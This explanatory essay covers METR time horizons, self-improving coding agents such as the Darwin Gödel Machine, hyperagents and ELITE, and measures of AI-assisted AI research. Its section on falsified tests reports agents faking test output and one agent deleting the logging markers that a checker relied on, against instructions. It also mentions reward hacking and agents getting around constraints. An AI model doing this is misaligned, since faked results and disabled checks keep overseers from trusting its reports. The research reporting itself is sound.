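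If the agent catches and repairs nine out of every ten errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. By the same formula, a job of 100 steps then succeeds 90% of the time, and a job of almost 700 steps still succeeds more than half the time. A modest improvement in reliability, or in catching mistakes, can therefore greatly lengthen the jobs an agent can finish. The Bun agents made thousands of errors, but most did no lasting damage because a compiler, test or reviewer exposed them.

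The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but real errors often aren't. A wrong assumption at the start can spoil everything that follows, and a test that misses one mistake will probably miss others of the same kind. In the running example, the checks caught the loss of precision because somebody had written one for it.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need to do the work. METR introduced its chart of these horizons, its best-known work, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

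METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for reward hacking in the runs. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the length of the task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the curve uses the logarithm of the length. One can write it as

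success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon doesn't apply to all kinds of work, because the tasks used to measure it are nearly all technical and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

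One can compare the 50% and 80% horizons with the idea of compounding errors. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, however long the task is. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 0.5 raised to the power t/h. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. A 16-hour horizon would give about 5.2 hours at 80%. The reported figures for Claude Mythos Preview are lower. One is 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours. METR's 16 hours was itself a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon is longer, the constant-failure model predicts an 80% horizon above 5.2 hours, and the gap is wider still.

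The gap suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. An agent fails some fairly short tasks and succeeds at some much longer ones, so its success rate falls more gradually with length than the constant-failure model predicts. METR's results for GPT-5 also suggest this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about one task in twenty. The estimate for Mythos Preview is still a weak basis for a precise comparison, because METR had few tasks long enough to show how steeply the model's success rate falls.

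This matters if the engineer wants to retry after a failure. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 88% of the time. With a pattern like GPT-5's, at least one of three would succeed on only about five tasks in eight, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks the agent always fails. She also needs a reliable way to tell which attempt worked.

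METR does not report a 99% horizon. Under the constant-failure model, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of at most about 14 minutes. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

### The latest horizons

The horizons have grown extremely fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these approximate values from METR's chart:

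| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In a 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR attributed the growth mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which fits how errors compound over a long task.

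By early 2026, METR's test was becoming too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The model's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly warned that the estimate was very noisy. The results also became more sensitive to how METR analysed them. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. When it added Mythos Preview in May, METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

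*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that METR released in November 2026, which includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, says that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubled every seven months, the older rate. These figures are second-hand, and the human times for the longest tasks are estimates.

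A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1, but not the growth since, falls in this flat range, so the chart probably exaggerates how much models improved between those two.

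A long project also isn't necessarily a long task. METR requires a task to be a coherent whole that people can't easily divide among themselves, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of the Bun port was divisible, since agents could translate most files separately. Sumner's estimate of a year for human engineers therefore doesn't imply a one-year horizon, although some of the work, such as untangling interdependent parts of the program, required understanding the whole program.

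### Time horizons and ordinary work

The strongest objections to the chart concern how well its tasks represent real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He criticises the small and unrepresentative group of people whose times METR used, and quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks are all scored by programs, none involves working with other agents, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes have severe consequences in only a few. The last difference matters for compounding errors because an agent can often undo a bad edit in a test, but may not be able to repair the damage from one in a live training run.

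Witkin's conclusion goes too far. The chart shows that newer models complete longer technical tasks, and a benchmark can be useful for comparing models without resembling an office. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single number can't describe what an agent can do.

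Figures from inside AI companies allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents completed less than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, was far shorter than a working week. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon in such work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he allows for vague or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the project might be up to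 ten times faster. Naam points out that this doesn't explain the whole gap.

He is right that the chart greatly overstates how much ordinary research work one can hand to an agent. His claim that progress in real work is much slower than the forecasts depends partly on which success rate one looks at. He bases it on the 80% horizon, which grew slowly between June and October. But agents completed four-to-eight-hour tasks more often in October than two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task agents could complete at those lower success rates roughly doubled or more in seven months.

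OpenAI's success rates also fall more slowly with task length than they would if agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task. In that case, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would become about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual rate was 35%. As with GPT-5, the kind of task also seems to matter. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

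METR's November tests included tasks for which success is harder to define. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can't check its work on either task by running it and reading the result, as the speed-up agent does after every edit.

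## What self-improvement means and how self-rewriting agents work

When the speed-up agent finishes its job, the engineer's script is faster and the agent is exactly as it was. To say what it would take for the agent itself to improve, one first has to settle what the agent consists of. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, write it as a pair:

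A = (θ, Σ)

An agent improves itself when it causes a change in its model's weights (θ) or its scaffold (Σ) that lasts beyond the current task and raises its later performance. In the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to reverse, while changes to the weights are slower but more stable.

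### Six cases

People use "self-improvement" for anything from a model correcting its own draft to a company training its next model. These cases differ in what changes, who chose the change, and whether the change makes the system better at improving itself later.

| Case | What changes | Who chooses the change | Does it help later improving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent retries after a failed check | Only the current work | The agent | No |
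| An agent saves a note | Scaffold (memory) | The agent | Only if the note is about how to improve |
| A program plays a game against itself | Weights | A training rule that people wrote | Partly |
| An agent rewrites its scaffold | Scaffold | The agent, within limits people set | Possibly |
| An agent's weights are new after retraining | Weights | Whoever picks the data and the method | Possibly |
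| Engineers use AI to write training code | The next model's weights | Mostly the engineers | Yes, if the next model writes better training code |

When the speed-up agent restored full precision after a failed check, it improved the script, but its next job would start from the same weights and scaffold. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses a looser definition of self-improvement that includes such retries. It also reports that retries need outside evidence to work well. Models that only reread their own reasoning mostly fail to correct it, and sometimes make it worse.

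A saved note persists because memory is part of the scaffold. The island agents that wrote down how to make new cubes built more towers in later sessions. That note didn't make them better at discovering techniques, though one such as "test one change at a time" might have.

In self-play, a program always faces an opponent about as strong as itself, so its practice gets better as it does. But the rule that turns games into new weights stays the same, and skill at Go doesn't help a program write a better rule. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the self-play systems of 2017, which reached superhuman strength at Go and chess with learning algorithms that people had designed. Absolute Zero, which wrote its own programming exercises, has the same limitation.

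Changes an agent makes to its scaffold can help it make later ones. If the speed-up agent adds to its permanent tools the program that finds where two versions of a calculation diverge, it can use that program to debug the next change to its own code.

When an agent's weights are retrained, it is often hard to say who chose the change. If an engineer collects the agent's successful runs and trains the model on them overnight, the agent has contributed only data. If the agent selects the runs, picks a training method and starts the job, it has made most of the choice itself. People can also do much of the selecting without getting credit. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, became famous for rewriting its own problem-solving rules. But according to Ren, Chen and colleagues, its success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules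 by hand.

Engineers at AI companies increasingly use AI to write training code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a possible form of recursive improvement, even though no single program changes itself. The system that improves consists of people, agents and computers, and the improvements from one cycle must add to its capacity to improve in the next. A rising share of AI-written code isn't enough to show that this is happening.

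### When self-improvement is recursive

Self-improvement is recursive if it also makes the system better at producing further improvements. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes this definition easier to apply by separating the parts an agent uses to do its tasks from the parts that run only during improvement, such as training code or the rule for deciding which version to keep. An agent can go through hundreds of updates while the training code and that rule stay as people wrote them.

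*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint that researchers in China posted in September 2026, grades AI systems on five levels. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people lead most of the development at the lower levels, while systems at higher levels get better at finding their own weaknesses. At the highest levels, systems also work out how to fix those weaknesses and eventually improve how they improve themselves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robots that learn reusable skills, rates its own system on a five-level scale with the same top level. It places the system at the first three levels and does not claim it reaches the fifth.

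A scale like this describes what a system does, but not how well it works. A program could rewrite its own training procedure every night and keep getting worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the evidence for self-improvement from L0 to L3. At L0, a system adapts during a task but loses the change when the task resets, as with the speed-up agent's retry. At L1, the gain carries over to later, independent attempts, as a useful note would. At L2, the system has revised part of its own improvement procedure, and later updates use the revision. L3 requires a controlled experiment in which the old and new improvement procedures are given the same starting agent, tasks and budget, and the new one produces a better agent.

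Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that current experiments lead convincingly to full recursive self-improvement. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* reports his objection and describes one such experiment. Earlier in 2026, the system A-Evolve-Training ran four rounds of training on a language model with 30 billion weights. It tried different training methods, used earlier results to adjust later experiments, and slightly raised the model's benchmark scores. Bentley points out that systems have improved through feedback for decades, for instance in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He considers it far harder to build AI that does research on its own, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world.

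Bentley is right that improvement through feedback is nothing new, and that four rounds with a slight gain can't show whether improvement would continue. But most of the older systems improved by a fixed rule, whereas A-Evolve-Training also adjusted how it trained the model. His list of requirements may also be too strict. A system that only found better training methods could speed up its own development considerably, even if people still built the chips.

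### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will help. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment, and a quantity for it to maximise, called utility. One part of the program works on its ordinary task while another searches for proofs. When the program finds a proof that switching to new code would bring more expected utility than keeping the old code and searching further, it makes the switch. The new code can also change how the program searches for proofs.

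The Gödel machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to other formal statements, including themselves. A program needs a similar kind of self-reference to prove theorems about its own code.

If the axioms are true, a Gödel machine never makes a change that lowers its expected utility. But hardly any useful change to a modern agent comes with the proof that a Gödel machine requires. Suppose the speed-up agent considers adding a tool that runs tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another, so even this seemingly obvious improvement would need a proof. The agent would need a mathematical account of both the tasks it will meet and how a model with billions of weights responds to the tool's output, and nobody can supply either. Zhang, Hu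 and colleagues conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions about the system.

Schmidhuber had already worked on a less demanding rule in the 1990s. Under his "success-story algorithm", a program keeps a change it has made to itself only while the change is followed by faster reward, and otherwise undoes it. The test is experience instead of proof, and the language-model systems do much the same.

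### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, by researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, tests each change to an agent's code on coding problems. It starts with an archive of one agent. In the published experiments, this agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, edited the agent's code, and the model's weights never changed.

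In each iteration, the software first picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never drops to zero. An agent that scores 30% and has no children can therefore be more likely to be picked than one that scores 40% and has several.

The parent then examines the logs of its benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature, such as a way to view a few lines of a file instead of all of it. The software gives the parent this proposal as an ordinary coding task, except that the code to change is a copy of the parent's own, which becomes the child once edited.

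Next, the software tests the child on ten benchmark tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and tests promising children on more. It archives any child that runs and can still edit a codebase, even if the child doesn't beat its parent, and discards the rest. Zhang, Hu and colleagues keep weaker agents because a feature that helps little at first may become valuable after a later change, as larger batches could in the speed-up job.

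The researchers ran 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (problems from real Python projects) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The new features included better editing tools, ways to manage a full context window, and a step in which the agent reviewed its own proposed solutions. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000 because every new agent had to attempt benchmark tasks.

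Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two controls. In one, the original agent made every edit, rather than its improved successors. In the other, the software kept no archive, and each agent built on the latest version. The full system outperformed both. The first comparison is more informative about recursion because it suggests that the later agents were better than the original at improving agents.

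The researchers expected this because editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should get better at editing itself. The Polyglot experiment tests this less directly, because Claude made the edits while o3-mini, an OpenAI model, took the tests. In both experiments, people wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the agents could not change them.

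### Falsified tests and a flawed benchmark

The researchers found that some agents faked test results. An agent would write text that looked like a testing tool's output and showed the tests passing, although the agent had never run the tool. The fake output stayed in the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its code worked.

The researchers then asked the system to remove this fault. The scaffold put markers in the log whenever an agent actually used a tool, and a checking program used the markers to spot fabricated output. One agent removed the code that wrote the markers, against explicit instructions. It got a perfect score because the checking program could no longer detect fabrications, but it had not fixed the fault. This is reward hacking, as in METR's tests, but here the agent made a lasting change to its own code. If nobody had noticed, its descendants would have inherited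 the change.

SWE-bench has since lost much of its credibility too. Each of its tasks is a real problem from a public software project, and an agent's solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened, on the understanding that every task was solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, the 27.6% of the set that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it no longer considers the benchmark a good measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

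The faults make a score of 50% hard to interpret, but they probably don't explain the rise from 20%. The first and last agents used the same model and took the same tests, so bad tests would have lowered both scores. Memorised solutions could have favoured the later agent only if its scaffold was better at getting the model to recall them. The score on Polyglot, which is less widely used and so less likely to be in the training data, also more than doubled. Choosing the best of many agents by their scores does overstate its ability somewhat, since some of its success will have been luck.

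### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding and self-improvement being the same skill. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, some of whom worked on that system, give poetry as a case where this fails, because an agent that learns to write better poems hasn't learned to edit its own code. The instructions for proposing new features are also fixed, so an agent can't change how it looks for its own weaknesses.

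A hyperagent combines two agents in one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. In an experiment on predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, the meta agent might rewrite the prompt for judging papers. It might also add a file to record which edits worked, so that it can make better ones later. The hyperagents did develop persistent memory and ways to track their own performance.

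On Polyglot, the hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although the researchers hadn't tailored them to coding. They also did much better than the older system at reviewing papers and at writing reward functions for robots. The researchers then moved hyperagents that had developed on those two tasks to a new one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The hyperagents produced better graders, and nearly all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the transferred task agent.

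This comes close to the L3 standard because it isolates the improver and shows that it got better at improving. However, *Hyperagents* states that the results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The models' weights, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed in these experiments, and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in the main runs.

### Comparing variants

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive contains hundreds of attempts at the same tasks by different agents, but an agent that edits itself learns from only one failure at a time. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the agent compare attempts. It can search for a weakness common to two of its own attempts at different tasks, or look at how an agent from another branch of the archive handled a task that it failed itself.

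When an agent fails a task that depends on eight features of its scaffold, any of the eight might be at fault. If it also fails a second task that shares only two of those features, and both failures have the same cause, the fault must be in one of those two. For example, the agent might run out of context on both tasks because it prints whole files. But if the failures have different causes, the comparison can wrongly rule out the other six features.

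Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help under a simple mathematical model, and support this with simulations. Both the proof and the simulations assume that the comparisons are informative, so the main evidence is the benchmark results. The rewritten scaffold raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3% with the model's weights held fixed. A different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9% with the same finished scaffold. This suggests that the scaffold contains generally useful ways of working, not just tricks for Qwen. How much it added for DeepSeek depends on that model's score with an ordinary scaffold.

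### Improving without test scores

In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues published ELITE, a system in which a model chooses changes to an agent by reading code, without using benchmark scores. In each generation, the model reads the agent's code, lists several weaknesses, and proposes a change for each. It makes each change in a separate copy of the agent, then reads the resulting programs and decides which changes complement each other, which overlap and which conflict. Finally, it writes a new version of the agent that combines the compatible changes. Fixed programs check only that the new agent runs and can still call its tools.

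ELITE's agent rose from 60.0% to 85.6% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. On the same tasks, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants do, reached 88.3%. The three final scores differ by fewer than two tasks, so the methods did about equally well. But ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, because it didn't run every new agent on benchmark tasks. Without further changes, its agent also scored 73.3% and 69.3% on two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot.

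Surprisingly, a model can pick good changes by reading code, plausibly because it had already learned from its training data what a good coding agent looks like, and the first agent lacked many standard features. If so, the method would work less well once the obvious improvements ran out, or in a field with a smaller body of good written advice. The fixed checks were also essential, since performance collapsed when the researchers removed the filter for broken versions.

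### Changing the scaffold and the weights

None of the systems from the Darwin Gödel Machine to ELITE change the model's weights. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change both the scaffold and the weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the logs of an agent that runs on another model, gpt-oss-120b. After each run, it either rewrites the agent's scaffold or chooses a reinforcement-learning method and trains a small set of added weights. In the experiments, it started by rewriting the scaffold and turned to training when progress stalled.

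On LawBench, the agent must read the facts of a Chinese criminal case and pick the right charge from 191 options. Scaffold changes raised its accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training then raised it to 70.1%. The previous best was 45.0%. SIA also beat the previous best on two other tasks. It wrote a program for graphics chips that ran in 1,017 microseconds, compared with 1,161, and it scored 0.289, compared with 0.240, at removing noise from biological data. On all three tasks, combining scaffold changes with training worked better than scaffold changes alone.

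Hebbar and colleagues believe that training gave the model an intuition for each field that no scaffold could provide. The LawBench result only weakly supports this, because the agent's scaffold had come to rely on a conventional statistical text classifier, and training rewarded the model for writing better classification programs, which isn't the same as understanding the law. The paper also describes the training rewards as coming from running these programs on the test cases. If so, the model was trained on the same cases used to score it, and 70.1% probably overstates how well the agent would do on new ones.

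SIA's recursion is also limited, because Claude improves the other model but does not itself improve from round to round. A-Evolve-Training is the closest comparison because it also automates changes to a model's weights, but its reported gain was much smaller.

### Dependence on a reliable score

Nearly all of these systems need some way to tell whether a change helped, and Chen and colleagues found the same throughout the literature. They rank the possible signals by trustworthiness, with formal proof checkers at the top, code near the top because one can run it, and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with more trustworthy signals.

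Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their own translations of whole documents. The revisions improved the fluency, style and terminology of the text but did much less to make it faithful to the original. A system that selected its changes by how good the translations sounded could keep improving its score while many of the mistranslations remained.

Even a good signal can become unreliable once a system optimises against it for long enough. Sakana AI reports that, over two years of building self-improving systems, it has seen changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find ways around their constraints. It calls these the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement. ELITE avoids tuning to a benchmark, but it does so by relying on the model's judgement of its own code, the signal that Chen and colleagues rank lowest.

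Most of the work in Chen and colleagues' survey improves systems against a fixed, external standard, and people check the results. They found very little research on systems that also rewrite their own standard of what counts as better. Such a system could escape the limits of a bad benchmark, but it could also raise its scores by adopting an easier standard, much as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did when it removed the markers.

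### Ceilings

Improvement against a fixed score has to slow down eventually. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, put this formally. If an agent's quality starts at V₀ on a scale that ends at 1, and round t adds a gain of ηₜ, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts with a score of 0.6 out of 1 can gain 0.05 per round for at most eight rounds. A limit like this applies to any score with a maximum, but it applies to ability only if ability has a maximum too. Otherwise, a system could keep getting better even as its score levelled off at 100%.

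Their main argument is about agents with frozen weights. They assume that each model has a best result that no scaffold can exceed, but that rewriting the scaffold can bring the agent closer to it by widening the range of changes the agent can make. For example, an agent that writes itself a script to run one test in isolation can check fixes it couldn't check before. Its progress might speed up for a while even though nobody has retrained the model.

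They did not test this hypothesis, but they propose an experiment in which researchers would hold the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries. They instead measured how agents behave with a fixed scaffold. They gave 30 agents four rounds each to fix 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. They also looked at 401 real programming sessions, in which the amount of changed code fell from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools showed the same pattern, so it may have nothing to do with AI.

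The 30 agents also tended to fail on the same problems. There was at least one problem that none of them solved. On 23 of the 55 problems (42%), a majority of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have got those 23 wrong. The average agent failed about 36% of the problems. If the failures had been independent and equally likely on every problem, at least half of the agents would have failed together on only about four. Adding more copies of an agent therefore helps mainly when a reliable test can pick out the copy that succeeded.

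This finding is narrow because the 30 agents were so similar. They came from running two Claude models five times with each of three kinds of feedback. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe the group as close to two distinct configurations. Agents built on models from different companies might fail on different problems, and a vote among them might work much better.

The Mendel Gödel Machine's results give the untested hypothesis some support, since a new scaffold raised a frozen model's score from 50.8% to 93.3%. They don't settle it, because the original agent might have solved many of the additional tasks with enough attempts. In that case, the new scaffold would have made the agent more reliable without extending what it could do. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model designed its own improvement process. That process beat fixed procedures with a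 strong model but did worse than them with a medium one, which fits the idea that the model limits what a scaffold can achieve.

For safety testing, it may not matter much whether a new scaffold lets an agent do new tasks or only makes it more reliable. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warn that developers schedule new assessments around training, so they can miss scaffold changes made between training runs. A developer who checked only for retraining would have recorded no change in the Qwen agent, even though its score nearly doubled.

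## How much AI now contributes to building AI

Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds are still research prototypes. AI companies mostly rely instead on their staff using agents to help build the next model. AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It has gone much further in some parts of that work than in others.

### The stages of AI research

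Suppose the engineer's team wonders whether the lower-precision arithmetic that sped up her script would also suit a model a thousand times larger. Somebody first has to decide that the question deserves weeks of computing time. Somebody then designs an experiment, perhaps comparing four model sizes, writes the code, starts the training runs and watches them for crashes. The team then has to judge whether a slight rise in errors is real or noise. Finally, the company decides whether to use lower precision in its next model.

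People still choose most of the research questions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It used the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities.

Models are getting better at designing experiments, but how quickly depends heavily on the measure. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* on results from TasteVal, a benchmark of research judgement. On its measure of experimental computing, performance recently doubled about every three months, a rate that would mean a sixteenfold gain in a year. On a stricter measure, the quality of the final result for a fixed budget, performance doubled every 14.6 months. The slower figure fits better with METR's November test, in which researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations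 useful.

AI has taken over coding more completely than any other stage of AI development, at least at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code. Agents also run many experiments, though OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. By August, according to therandomarchivist, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked, and about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform. Neither figure measures how much of the agents' work was useful.

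An agent can often work out from the logs why a run failed. It is harder to judge whether a successful run supports the conclusion someone wants to draw from it, and people usually make that judgment.

People also decide what to train, although agents can carry out a small version of this last stage. In the RSI Arena experiment, researchers gave ten agents a budget for experiments and a base model, which has only learned to continue text. All ten turned the base model into a working assistant. The best agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference assistant. But the researchers had already decided what kind of model to build, and the reference assistant showed that it was possible, whereas a company planning its next large model has to decide what to build without such proof.

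### What the companies measure

Anthropic has published several measures of how much Claude contributes to its work, and they count quite different things:

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code | Over 80% (May 2026) | Code added to Anthropic's shared codebase that Claude wrote |
| Merged code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level (second quarter of 2026) | Quantity of code per day |
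| Staff survey | 4 times (March 2026) | Median of 130 employees' estimates of how much Mythos Preview raised their output |
| R&D Automation Index | 26% (August 2026) | AI research and engineering work that Claude leads under human supervision |
| Training-code task | 52 times (April 2026) | How much faster a given training script runs after the model's edits |

The first figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025. It is easy to misread as a claim that AI does 80% of the research. Suppose that writing code takes up a share c of an engineer's working time, and that an agent writes a share a of her code in no time at all. If nothing else changes, she works faster by a factor of

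speed-up = 1 / (1 − ac)

If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and an agent writes 80% of that code, she works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the agent wrote all her code, she would work only 1.7 times as fast, because reading, planning, waiting for runs and interpreting results would take as long as before.

The formula leaves out effects in both directions. The engineer has to review what the agent writes, and the 20% she still writes may be the hardest part. But faster coding lets her try experiments she would otherwise have skipped, and agents help with the other stages too. So the share of code that agents write isn't enough to work out the overall speed-up.

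Quantity of code is not a much better measure. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company also thinks the fourfold estimate from its survey is a little too high. Anthropic cites METR's finding that programmers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. It also judged that Claude's code was still somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025. The Decoder's headline figure is higher than Anthropic's own figure of 80% for merged code.

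The R&D Automation Index comes closest to measuring research itself. Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026 and 26% in August, a striking increase for six months. It at least collaborated with the researchers in more than 90% of the tasks. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and "leads" doesn't mean Claude worked without people. The share of tasks is also a poor measure of their importance, because a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks and keep all the ones the next model depends on.

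The training-code task, by contrast, has an objective score, since anyone can time a script, but it covers only one kind of work.

OpenAI's claim about its research intern describes the intern's skill but not what share of the work it does. OpenAI's own success rates show that in October, agents still couldn't finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, although the company's description of the intern refers to tasks of several days. Both can be true if researchers help the intern during the task, as they do with human interns.

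Google has made fewer claims that can be checked. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year. therandomarchivist reports both statements, neither of which included a number. Executives also have good reason to sound optimistic on earnings calls.

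### The tests behind GPT-6.2 Astra's rating

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published a safety testing report, called a system card, for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

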